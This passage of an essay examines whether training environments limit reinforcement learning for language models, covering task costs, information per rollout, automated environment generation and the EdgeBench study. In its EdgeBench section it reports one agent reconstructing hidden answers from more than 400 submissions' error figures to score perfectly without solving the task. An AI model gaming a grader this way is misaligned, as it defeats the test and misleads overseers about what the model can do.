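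A lab that spends $2,400 on computing to run each task has good reason to pay more for better tasks. Suppose that half of all $100 tasks turn out to be useless, but only a tenth of all $1,000 tasks, and that the lab discovers this after training on them. Each useful task then costs $5,000 in total if the lab buys the cheap kind ($2,500 divided by a half) and about $3,800 if it buys the expensive kind. If computing cost only $240 per task, a useful task would cost $680 with the cheap kind and nearly $1,400 with the expensive kind. The case for paying more therefore depends on how much computing power goes into each task. Trial runs that catch bad tasks early would also favour the cheap kind.

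| Tokens per rollout | Cost per million tokens | Rollouts per run | Runs | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $15 | 64 | 5 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $15 | 64 | 5 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | $5 | 64 | 5 | $800 |
| 500,000 | $15 | 16 | 5 | $600 |
| 500,000 | $5 | 16 | 5 | $200 |

The top row uses the rollout length of August 2025 and shows why Erdil and colleagues already thought it inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task. The table includes rows with 16 rollouts because the essay attributes its figure of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published method used 16 per question. Xiaomi also used 16 for MiMo-V2.6. Still, 64 is plausible for hard tasks, since several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

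The rows at $5 reflect an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks customers could easily pay three times what the computing power costs the lab. Greenblatt agrees with the direction of the argument, and had independently suggested that spending on an environment could reasonably be within a factor of ten of the computing cost of training on it. But Greenblatt estimated that computing cost at $10 to $1,000 even for a hard software task, and thought the forecast overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. Labs also train on many smaller tasks, which need far fewer tokens. Someone replied that hard software tasks often take millions of tokens, and Greenblatt accepted that the gap is much smaller for the hardest ones.

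Another of Greenblatt's reasons for expecting low spending fits the idea of a bottleneck. Labs can buy more computing power from a large, established industry, but they can't easily spend much more on environments in a short time and get good ones. If so, labs may be spending less on environments than they would like.

### What labs have paid

About five months after the forecast, several interviewees told Barber and Denain that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. By summer 2026, when the year was nearly up, Brendan Foody, the head of Mercor, gave a range of $50 to $10,000 in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. His example of a typical order was legal tasks at $2,000 each. An expert might spend ten hours on each task at $150 an hour, so labour would cost $1,500 before Mercor added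 its margin.

The forecast was therefore too high for most tasks, at least on the early-2026 figures, but about right for the expensive ones. Greenblatt's correction looks closer to the average, but nobody has published one, and Foody's range is so wide that the average could fall almost anywhere in it.

Mechanize's tasks are probably among the expensive ones. Mechanize tells job applicants that a typical task takes one engineer about a week. Most of that time goes to checking and repairing the grader. It advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for these engineers, or $6,000 to $8,000 per task over a 50-week year, before other costs. The price to each lab could be lower if several labs buy the same task. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks sell for four to five times as much as shared ones, so a supplier that spends $7,000 on a task might hope to recover it from four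 buyers at $1,750 each.

Tasks may get more expensive as models improve, because each new one has to be too hard for a better model. New engineers tend to underestimate current coding agents, and Mechanize advises them to make their first idea ten times harder. It expects tasks to eventually need whole teams of engineers, but it also expects AI to do more of the work of making them, which would push costs down.

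Erdil and colleagues also predicted that labs would prefer quality to quantity, and replace large numbers of low-paid contractors with full-time experts. Labs do now use highly paid experts, but they still want large quantities of work. Foody told Sequoia Capital that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, and that Mercor's network of experts had worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. For comparison, Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

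Suppliers also price environments separately from tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, for a total of several million dollars, a small sum for OpenAI. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts with suppliers are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

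### Environments against compute

Total spending is harder to estimate. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI's computing power for research and development was projected to cost in 2026. The comparison is rough because OpenAI is the larger company and its figure presumably includes pretraining and experiments as well as RL, so the gap within RL at a single lab may be much smaller than nineteen to one. Barber and Denain still expect spending on compute to far exceed spending on environments after adjusting for the companies' sizes.

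Later figures are larger but cover more than environments. Mercor's annualized revenue had recently doubled to about $2 billion, according to Foody's interviewer at Sequoia Capital. That figure includes sales to companies other than AI labs. China's six biggest labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The article gives no separate estimate for environments.

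For a smaller company, tasks can cost more than compute. Foody described a training run in which Mercor used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of compute to improve GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model. The model's score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. For a leading lab, compute is the bigger expense because the lab trains a much larger model and can use each task in several runs.

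None of this spending comes close to buying the number of tasks that Barnett and colleagues had in mind. Ten thousand years of non-stop work is about 88 million hours. If each task represented ten hours of human work, a lab would need 8.8 million tasks. At $2,000 each, they would cost about $17.5 billion, and buying 50,000 a month would take almost fifteen years. A lab would need fewer tasks if they were longer, but each would cost more. Foody says that some of Mercor's tasks take a person up to a month. Labs can't reach that scale by buying hand-made tasks at today's pace, so they must either find a cheaper source, such as existing software, or get by with far fewer tasks than the estimate suggests.

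Many of those who call environments the bottleneck also sell them, including Mechanize and Mercor. Bespoke Labs, another supplier, raised $40 million on the bet that agents need better places to practise more than they need bigger models (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Some people on the buying side also have a stake. Bespoke's investors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Mechanize lists Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as an investor. Patel, whose website carries the essay on the labs' bet, has invested in Mechanize too. Ngo's argument predates this market. What labs pay is better evidence than what suppliers write, but it shows only that labs value good tasks, not that another million dollars would do more good there than in compute. Kourabi and Patel think that Anthropic deals with so many suppliers partly to make environments a commodity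 and bring the price down.

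## The case that the limit lies in pretraining, compute or the algorithms themselves

Two groups doubt that environments are the main limit, but they disagree about what is. One thinks that reinforcement learning works mainly because of what a model has already learned in pretraining, and that progress after that depends mainly on computing power. The other, which includes Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that today's learning algorithms are too weak.

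### OpenAI's first bet on environments

OpenAI built environments long before there was a market for them. *The Second Half* (2025), by Shunyu Yao, who worked at the company when it came out, describes a plan to turn every digital activity into an environment, so that a clever enough algorithm would learn them all. OpenAI first built Gym, a standard set of games for testing RL, and then World of Bits and Universe, which aimed to turn the internet and the whole computer into a game.

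The algorithms did learn to play Dota, a complicated team video game, and to control a robotic hand. But OpenAI never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web, and agents that had trained in one domain were no good in another. (This is the same Universe that a commenter used as a counterexample to Ngo.)

Yao thinks the missing ingredient was prior knowledge, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 later gained from training on text. At first, even that knowledge wasn't enough. In 2019 Yao trained an agent built on GPT-2 to play text-based games. It took millions of steps to get better at a single game, and the skill didn't carry over to new ones. People cope much better with an unfamiliar game because they can stop and think, for example, that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon and should try the locked chests.

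In RL terms, thinking is an unusual action because it changes nothing outside the model and the possible thoughts are endless. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A random choice earns $500,000 on average, but adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces the expected winnings to zero. The empty boxes represent thoughts. A model without prior knowledge would get lost among them, but one that has read about thousands of similar situations can use its thoughts to work out where the money is.

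Yao concludes that researchers had their priorities backwards. They worked hardest on algorithms, took environments as given and ignored prior knowledge, which turned out to matter most. With a good pretrained model that can reason, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

This history is good evidence that environments weren't enough without pretraining, but much weaker evidence about what limits progress now that strong pretrained models exist. On that question, Yao sounds a lot like the people who build environments. Yao writes that a new method designed for one task might improve results on it by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without being designed for that task. That leaves researchers to choose what to train AI to do and how to measure whether it helps.

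Yao says the usual tests differ from real work in two ways. An agent in a test receives its task, works alone and gets a score, but a customer service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Tests also treat tasks as independent, but a Google engineer gets faster at fixing bugs in a codebase after months of working on it. Yao wants tasks that drop these assumptions, because the existing recipe will soon solve most tasks that rely on them.

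### How little information a rollout provides

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries instead that RL gets very little information for the computing power it uses. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) measures that information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and then sees the correct one. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, each token can provide up to about 16 bits of information. Once the model knows the language, most tokens are fairly predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model has to write a whole rollout to receive at most one bit.

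| Training | Tokens before feedback | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, early | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, most of the run | 1 | About 3 bits |
| RL on hard mathematics problems | 10,000 or more | 0.0001 bits |
| RL on long agent tasks | About 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

The last row is a guess, based on how many tokens the evaluation group METR allowed OpenAI's o3 on software tasks. If it is roughly right, RL on the longest tasks provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computing power as pretraining.

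*Bits per sample*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, points out that a rollout usually provides less than one bit. If a task has pass rate $p$, its score is worth on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and only 0.08 bits at 1%. So the argument also gives labs a reason to care about tasks. Replacing a task that the model passes 1% of the time with one that it passes half the time yields about twelve times as much information from the same number of rollouts.

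Partial credit also lets a score carry more information. A rubric with ten criteria has eleven possible fractional scores, so each score can carry up to about 3.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for pass or fail. Ord accepts this but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very detailed score.

Ord also concedes that some bits are worth more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful to know, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board isn't. This weakens the argument considerably, because nobody knows how many bits about wording are worth one bit about success.

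After this concession, Ord still has to explain how RL has done so well on so little information. Ord's best guess is that RL produces strong abilities, but only in a narrow range of tasks. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that no one at the lab had in mind, so each new GPT model could do things its makers hadn't expected. As RL takes up more of training, Ord expects fewer such surprises and expects models to improve mainly at what labs choose to train them on. If so, the choice of tasks would matter more than it did when pretraining dominated, even though Ord explains the problem in terms of information.

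### What it costs to scale up RL

Labs can compensate for inefficiency by spending more, and in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord tries to work out how much this helps. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against the computing power used for RL, and the other against inference compute, the computing power the finished model uses to think about its answers.

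A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half as many points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

The comparison with pretraining is rougher. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one of these steps takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, so Ord estimates that one GPT-sized step would take a million times more RL compute.

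Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because labs started from almost nothing. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by less than a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10. Ord thought scaling up RL might produce one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which labs would mostly have to pay for longer thinking every time someone used a model.

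Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on RL scaling. The second point seems fair, because the main evidence is a few charts from one company, on one kind of mathematics problem, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts.

Ord's two arguments also support each other less than they appear to. Suppose accuracy rises with compute $C$ as $a + b\log_{10}C$, and RL is 10,000 times less efficient. Then accuracy becomes

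$$a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000} = (a - 4b) + b\log_{10}C$$

which is a lower line with the same slope. To explain a flatter slope, RL would have to become less efficient as training goes on. That could happen if rollouts keep getting longer, but low information alone doesn't imply it.

The o1 and o3 charts don't show which tasks OpenAI used, which is their biggest gap as evidence about bottlenecks. Returns to compute might diminish because RL is inherently inefficient or because the model had already learned most of what those tasks could teach it, and the curve would look much the same either way. Barnett and colleagues assume that a lab with far more compute would also need far more tasks, and the charts don't rule that out.

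### Better environments as part of the trend

Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, argues against expecting better RL environments to cause a sudden jump in progress. Some people expected one in mid-2025 because they thought labs had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that performance would shoot up once labs got good ones. Greenblatt thinks better environments will drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, though probably not the largest part. But they already drove a lot of it in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend includes their effect.

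The same reasoning applies to advances other than environments. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances and would slow without them, and each one feels enormous to the people working on it. Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in the last 20 years or so that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and possibly generative pretraining.

Greenblatt considers four replies:

- Labs may have only just started to take environment quality seriously. Greenblatt answers that the people and money would come from other work that was nearly as valuable, so the trend would probably continue. Progress would speed up if environments were a far better use of resources and labs had so far missed most of the benefit, but Greenblatt saw little public evidence of that.
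- Models may soon be able to build good environments for themselves. Greenblatt expects this to arrive gradually, because models will help people build mediocre environments first. A new class of high-quality environments might take an engineer a few days, so a model would need to complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time. Greenblatt guessed that this was about three years away.
- Labs may be botching their training runs and about to stop. Greenblatt thinks they will always botch them to some extent, since each big run is at a scale they haven't tried before. Even a fourfold gain in efficiency is worth only about half a year of progress.
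- OpenAI may have had a secret advance in checking answers, which helped its model reach gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt thought the advance was probably real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without it.

This is a good argument against expecting a jump, but a weaker one against a bottleneck, because a lab might need better environments every year just to stay on the trend. Judging by Greenblatt's own numbers, labs should spend heavily on environments. A twentieth of a large lab's budget could easily be $1 billion, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. Greenblatt also expects research into making environments to help labs get more from both that money and their training compute, although its results may be less useful for later models than other kinds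 of algorithmic progress.

In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov said he expected labs to get good at this kind of RL in 2026 or 2027, because rivals had taken a similar amount of time to catch up with OpenAI's first chatbots. Any jump might therefore have appeared in 2026.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of long tasks from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offers a partial check. The researchers took 18 tasks on which recent models made similar first attempts and measured how much each model improved in two hours. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the leading models, it fits an exponential trend well, doubling about every three months.

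That is very fast progress without an obvious jump, which fits Greenblatt's picture. But the series begins in the same month as the essay, so it can't show whether progress was already that fast before then. The results also don't separate the effect of environments from the effects of bigger pretrained models, more compute or better algorithms. They don't settle Ord's forecast either, because although every model had the same two hours, a newer one may have used more compute in that time, and Ord expected gains from using more compute to continue.

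Greenblatt predicted that models would gradually start building their own environments, and so far that looks about right. Xiaomi, for example, now uses models for much of the checking but still buys tasks from outside the company.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton rejects the assumption, more or less shared by everyone discussed so far, that the learning algorithms are good enough. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the start-up of the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas" (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

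This argument is based on the big world hypothesis. In a talk listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*, Javed described it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore can't represent the best way to act in every situation, however well it is trained.

A toy example shows why this favours learning that never stops. An agent walks through a world of many regions, spending 100 steps in each. Each region has a fixed value of 0 or 1, and the two are equally common. At every step the agent predicts the local value and then sees it, but it can only store one number. If it has to fix that number in advance, the best choice is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If it can overwrite the number with the last value it saw, it is wrong only on entering a new region, and only half the time, so its average squared error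 is 0.5/100, or 0.005. Continuing to learn makes the error 50 times smaller, even though the world never changes, because the agent can't store the values of all the regions at once.

Sutton and Javed think real agents are in this position and should keep updating their approximations as they go. Most language models don't, because their parameters stay fixed after training. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton says "All learning is continual" and finds it odd that the field needs a special name for it.

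Both sides could be right about the algorithms because they want different things from them. GRPO may be good at raising pass rates, but Sutton and Javed want an agent that can keep learning for years without losing what it already knows. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. He and Javed aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. These are still ambitions, and nobody has yet shown such a system matching a leading language model.

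Their case against synthetic data follows from the same hypothesis. If the world is far bigger than any agent, it is also far bigger than any simulator that people or models can build. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…*, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake", partly because nobody can synthesise other people's minds and partly because any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" compared with the real thing.

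These reasons apply much more strongly to some environments than to others. A code repository in a container is the real software, and a good copy of a spreadsheet program leaves out little that matters to an accountant, but a simulated customer leaves out most of what makes customers difficult. Environments can also be useful without being complete, as DeepSeek's bare question-and-answer setting showed. The hypothesis explains why practice in simulators will always leave something out, but it doesn't estimate how much an agent loses as a result.

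Some researchers who accept the hypothesis still want a simulator for testing algorithms. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that in existing tests of continual learning, making the agent bigger soon stops helping. In a big enough world, each proportional increase in the agent's size should keep closing the same fraction of the remaining gap. If making an agent ten times bigger halves its shortfall from 40 points to 20, the next tenfold increase should halve it again to 10. Research into better algorithms therefore also depends on designing better environments.

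People learn on the job, without a special training phase to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon be capable of the same continual learning, labs have no reason to buy environments for browsers and Excel, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. This argument leaves out the labs' bet that practice in enough environments will teach a model how to learn on the job.

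### Learning from the world instead of a copy

A year before founding Oak Lab, Sutton was more optimistic about existing methods. He and David Silver wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already powerful enough for the breakthroughs they had in mind. Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind and has since left to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

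The essay argues that human data is running out, and that synthetic data from any fixed procedure will soon be too easy for an improving agent. The data has to get harder as the agent gets better, which happens when the agent generates it by acting. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

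AlphaProof's proof checker is a purpose-built environment with a perfect grader. For most real-world tasks, Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, in which they act on the world directly and are rewarded according to the consequences. A fitness assistant might learn from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from the pupil's exam results. Silver and Sutton argue that if an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can never discover a strategy better than the expert would recognise.

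Silver and Sutton therefore need rich environments as much as Ngo does, but they expect to find them in the world, where measurements such as profit, error rates and energy use already exist. A lab would still have to choose which measurements to reward, because a user who wants to get fit wants more than a lower heart rate. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines the measurements according to the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is unhappy. This network would act as a grader, so someone would have to make sure it works.

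Learning from the real world also takes away the speed and the resets that make current training practical. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the loss of speed with the example of a new drug, which still has to go through trials that can't be done overnight. Resets matter because GRPO needs several rollouts from the same starting state, and nobody can return a patient or a company to an earlier state. Learning from a single stream of experience calls for other methods, such as estimating in advance how well things are likely to turn out. Silver and Sutton want to revive several older ideas of this kind, which RL for language models has mostly set aside. So the choice of algorithm depends partly on the environment, and moving to the real world would make weaknesses in the algorithms matter more.

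### How much agents improve while they work

EdgeBench was built to measure how well agents learn from an environment after training ends. It has 134 tasks in six areas: science and machine learning, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. They take human experts 57 hours on average. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, testing its ideas in its own workspace and submitting results to a separate judge, which returns a score or other feedback. ByteDance ran five models three times on each task, about 38,000 hours in total.

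| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

These are averages of the best score so far, out of 100. They follow a smooth curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

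where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there and $\beta$ sets how steep the climb is. A rough fit to the scores for Opus 4.8 gives a ceiling of about 55, with the halfway point after about 50 minutes. On that curve, another 12 hours would add less than two points. The ByteDance researchers caution that the fitted ceiling isn't an absolute limit. Still, the agents learned most of what they were going to learn in the first few hours.

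A best-so-far score can never fall, so it could rise through luck alone. To check for this, the researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks with the same 12-hour total, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run reached 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the agent used what it had found out earlier, at least for this model and these tasks.

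The process is uneven. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, which rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Much of the gain came after the judge's feedback showed that the model's estimates of the source's motion were the weakest part, so it concentrated on those.

In early versions of the tasks, some of the apparent learning was cheating. One agent used the error figures from more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden answers to a fluid dynamics problem, and scored a perfect 1.0 without solving it. The best attempt based on physics scored 0.165. ByteDance revised or dropped the affected tasks, but noted that its safeguards don't stop every such attack.

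Silver and Sutton would count what these agents do as learning, since their definition includes adapting to feedback without changing the network's parameters, but it falls far short of what Sutton and Javed want. The agents keep their notes, files and recent history during a run, and room for more history helps. Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours when it could keep a million tokens in context instead of 200,000. But the parameters never change and every task starts from the same model, so nothing GPT-5.5 learns in 12 hours on gravitational waves carries over to the next physics problem.

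EdgeBench also doesn't show how to make agents learn faster. The best models might owe their lead to pretraining, to RL in better environments or to algorithms their developers haven't published. An experiment could separate these by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing their learning curves, but EdgeBench only compares finished products. Its tasks resemble real work, but they run in closed containers with prompt, repeatable feedback that experts spent a lot of time preparing. In an ordinary job, agents would get feedback late or not at all.

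## The case that environments can be generated automatically

Some researchers accept that good environments matter and that labs are short of them, but expect the shortage to be temporary. Simple programs have generated mazes and game levels for decades, and language models can now write the code, data and tests that a training environment needs. If the models can do this well, the supply of environments will depend mostly on computing power, which labs can buy, and much less on experts, who are harder to find and supervise.

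### The problem problem

The hope of generating environments automatically is older than today's language models. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which a single player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge. Once a learner finds this by trial and error, the game has nothing more to teach it, however good the learning algorithm is. The paper calls this the "problem problem". An agent becomes only as clever as its problems require, so something has to keep producing new ones.

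In Go, whenever one player improves, the other faces a harder problem, and people are still learning the game after more than two thousand years. Leibo and colleagues use the word "autocurriculum" for a series of challenges that arise like this from competition or cooperation, without anyone designing them. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself are an example. They also show a limit of the idea, since every challenge AlphaGo Zero met was a position in Go.

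In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then a researcher at Uber, proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would automate the design of neural networks, the design of learning algorithms, and the creation of environments to learn in. He thought this might be the fastest path to general AI, and called the creation of environments the least studied and least understood of the three. POET, a first attempt at it, generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.

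### Rewarding a generator for useful difficulty

A program that generates environments at random will produce many that are trivial or impossible for the current learner. Rewarding the program whenever the learner fails makes this worse, because the surest way to earn that reward is to make every environment impossible.

PAIRED, a method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues published in 2020, rewards the generator for regret instead. Regret is the best achievable score in an environment minus the learner's score:

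$$\text{regret}(E) = \max_{\pi} V_{\pi}(E) - V_{\text{learner}}(E)$$

Here $V_{\pi}(E)$ is the average score in environment $E$ of an agent that acts according to $\pi$, and the maximum is over all possible ways of acting.

Two small mazes show the difference. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
Maze A        Maze B
. . . .       . . . .
. # # #       . # # .
. S # G       . S # G
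```

In both mazes the goal is two squares to the right of the start, behind a wall. In maze B the learner can get there in eight moves by going left, up and around. Maze A has one more block of wall, which makes the goal unreachable. Suppose reaching the goal scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and the learner usually pushes against the wall but finds the way around maze B in one attempt out of ten.

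| | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable score | 0 | 1 |
| Learner's average score | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reward for failure (1 minus the learner's score) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for regret | 0 | 0.9 |

A generator rewarded when the learner fails would produce maze A, where practice is useless, while one rewarded for regret would produce maze B. Once the learner solves maze B every time, the regret there falls to zero and the generator has to find a new maze.

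Nobody knows the best achievable score in an arbitrary environment, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's score minus the learner's. The generator and the antagonist are both trained to maximize this difference, which leads the generator towards mazes that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't. But if a maze has a solution that neither agent can find yet, its estimated regret is zero, just like that of maze A.

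### XLand

In 2021 DeepMind tried generating environments on a large scale with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Programs generated the terrain, the objects and the rules of each game, and the system kept adjusting each agent's tasks so that they were neither too easy nor too hard. The final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent trained on 3.4 million distinct tasks over 200 billion steps.

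DeepMind then tested the agents on games it had held out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could do. An agent can earn some reward without playing well, but the result was much broader than anything the Atari agents had managed.

XLand's generator could only recombine what its designers had put in. It could make new terrain or new rules about purple cubes, but not a spreadsheet. Someone still had to write a new generator for each quite different kind of environment, which is the sort of work language models have since become good at.

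### Language models as builders

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways of generating environments automatically. In symbolic synthesis, the builder writes code and rules that run like any other software. In neural synthesis, a neural network stands in for the environment and produces each observation. Neural synthesis is more flexible, but symbolic synthesis gives more reliable feedback because code can check what the agent did.

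DeepSeek used the symbolic approach for a model it released in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how an agent built general tool-use tasks:

1. The agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates relevant data and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the data. For trips, these include functions that list a city's hotels or look up details of a restaurant.
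3. It proposes a simple task, with one Python function that solves it and another that checks a solution. The solving function can use the tools and ordinary logic but can't read the database directly, which ensures that the task is solvable with the tools alone. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the functions until it passes.
4. It makes the task harder in stages and updates both functions each time. If the tools are no longer enough, it adds more.
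5. DeepSeek runs RL on the resulting tasks and keeps those that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, an average of about 2.4 each. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget rules for the second day depend on the hotel, and are looser for cheaper hotels. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan.

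Tasks like this are hard to solve but easy to check. Suppose the database has ten cities, each with ten hotels, 20 restaurants and ten attractions. For each day the traveller needs a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction, which gives 38,000 combinations per city. With 720 ways to choose three different cities in order, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible trips. A solver can narrow these down by reasoning but still has to search, while the checker only has to compare one trip with a short list of rules.

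Only about 5% of the 85,267 agent tasks that DeepSeek used came from the fully generated environments. Another 59% were model-written questions that used real web search. The rest used real coding tools and prompts taken from the internet.

### DeepSeek's two tests

DeepSeek first tested whether the generated tasks were hard enough to be useful. It ran four models on a sample of 50, and one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had built the tasks.

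| Model | Solved in one attempt | Within two | Within four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 75% | 82% |

The model that built the tasks solved only about 12% of them on a single attempt. Broken tasks would also lower the scores, but GPT-5 solved 82% of the sample within four attempts, so most of the tasks were probably sound. The sample is small, but the gap between 12% and 62% is far too large to be explained by which tasks DeepSeek happened to sample.

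DeepSeek's second test was whether training on these tasks improves performance on other tasks. It applied RL, using only the generated tasks, to a version of V3.2 that had learned only by imitation after pretraining. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test the use of software tools. V3.2-Exp, whose RL had covered only search and coding, did no better on these benchmarks than the imitation-only version.

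This is good evidence that generated tasks can teach something useful about using tools, but it doesn't show that they are as good as human-made ones. The comparison set generated tool-use tasks against search and code tasks, so the subject matter could explain the difference. A fairer test would have compared the generated tasks with an equal number of tool-use tasks written by experts.

### Training a model to build tasks

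By September 2026 DeepSeek was training a model specifically to build tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) divides a task into a problem, an environment and a grader. The model is rewarded for making difficult tasks in which all three parts are free of serious flaws. Rewarding difficulty alone would encourage broken tasks that can't be solved, just as rewarding a maze generator when solvers fail encourages impossible mazes. DeepSeek says the model's ability to build tasks is "far from perfect".

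For general office work, DeepSeek starts with records that employees and outside partners can volunteer from their daily use of the latest model. It builds imitations of the tools that appear in these records, with the same input formats, outputs and restrictions. Employees also report failures. For each one, the pipeline reconstructs the tools, the user's behaviour and the conditions in which the model went wrong, so that the model can practise in the situations where it failed.

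Coding tasks start either from these work sessions or from popular public repositories on GitHub. Several agents then divide up the work:

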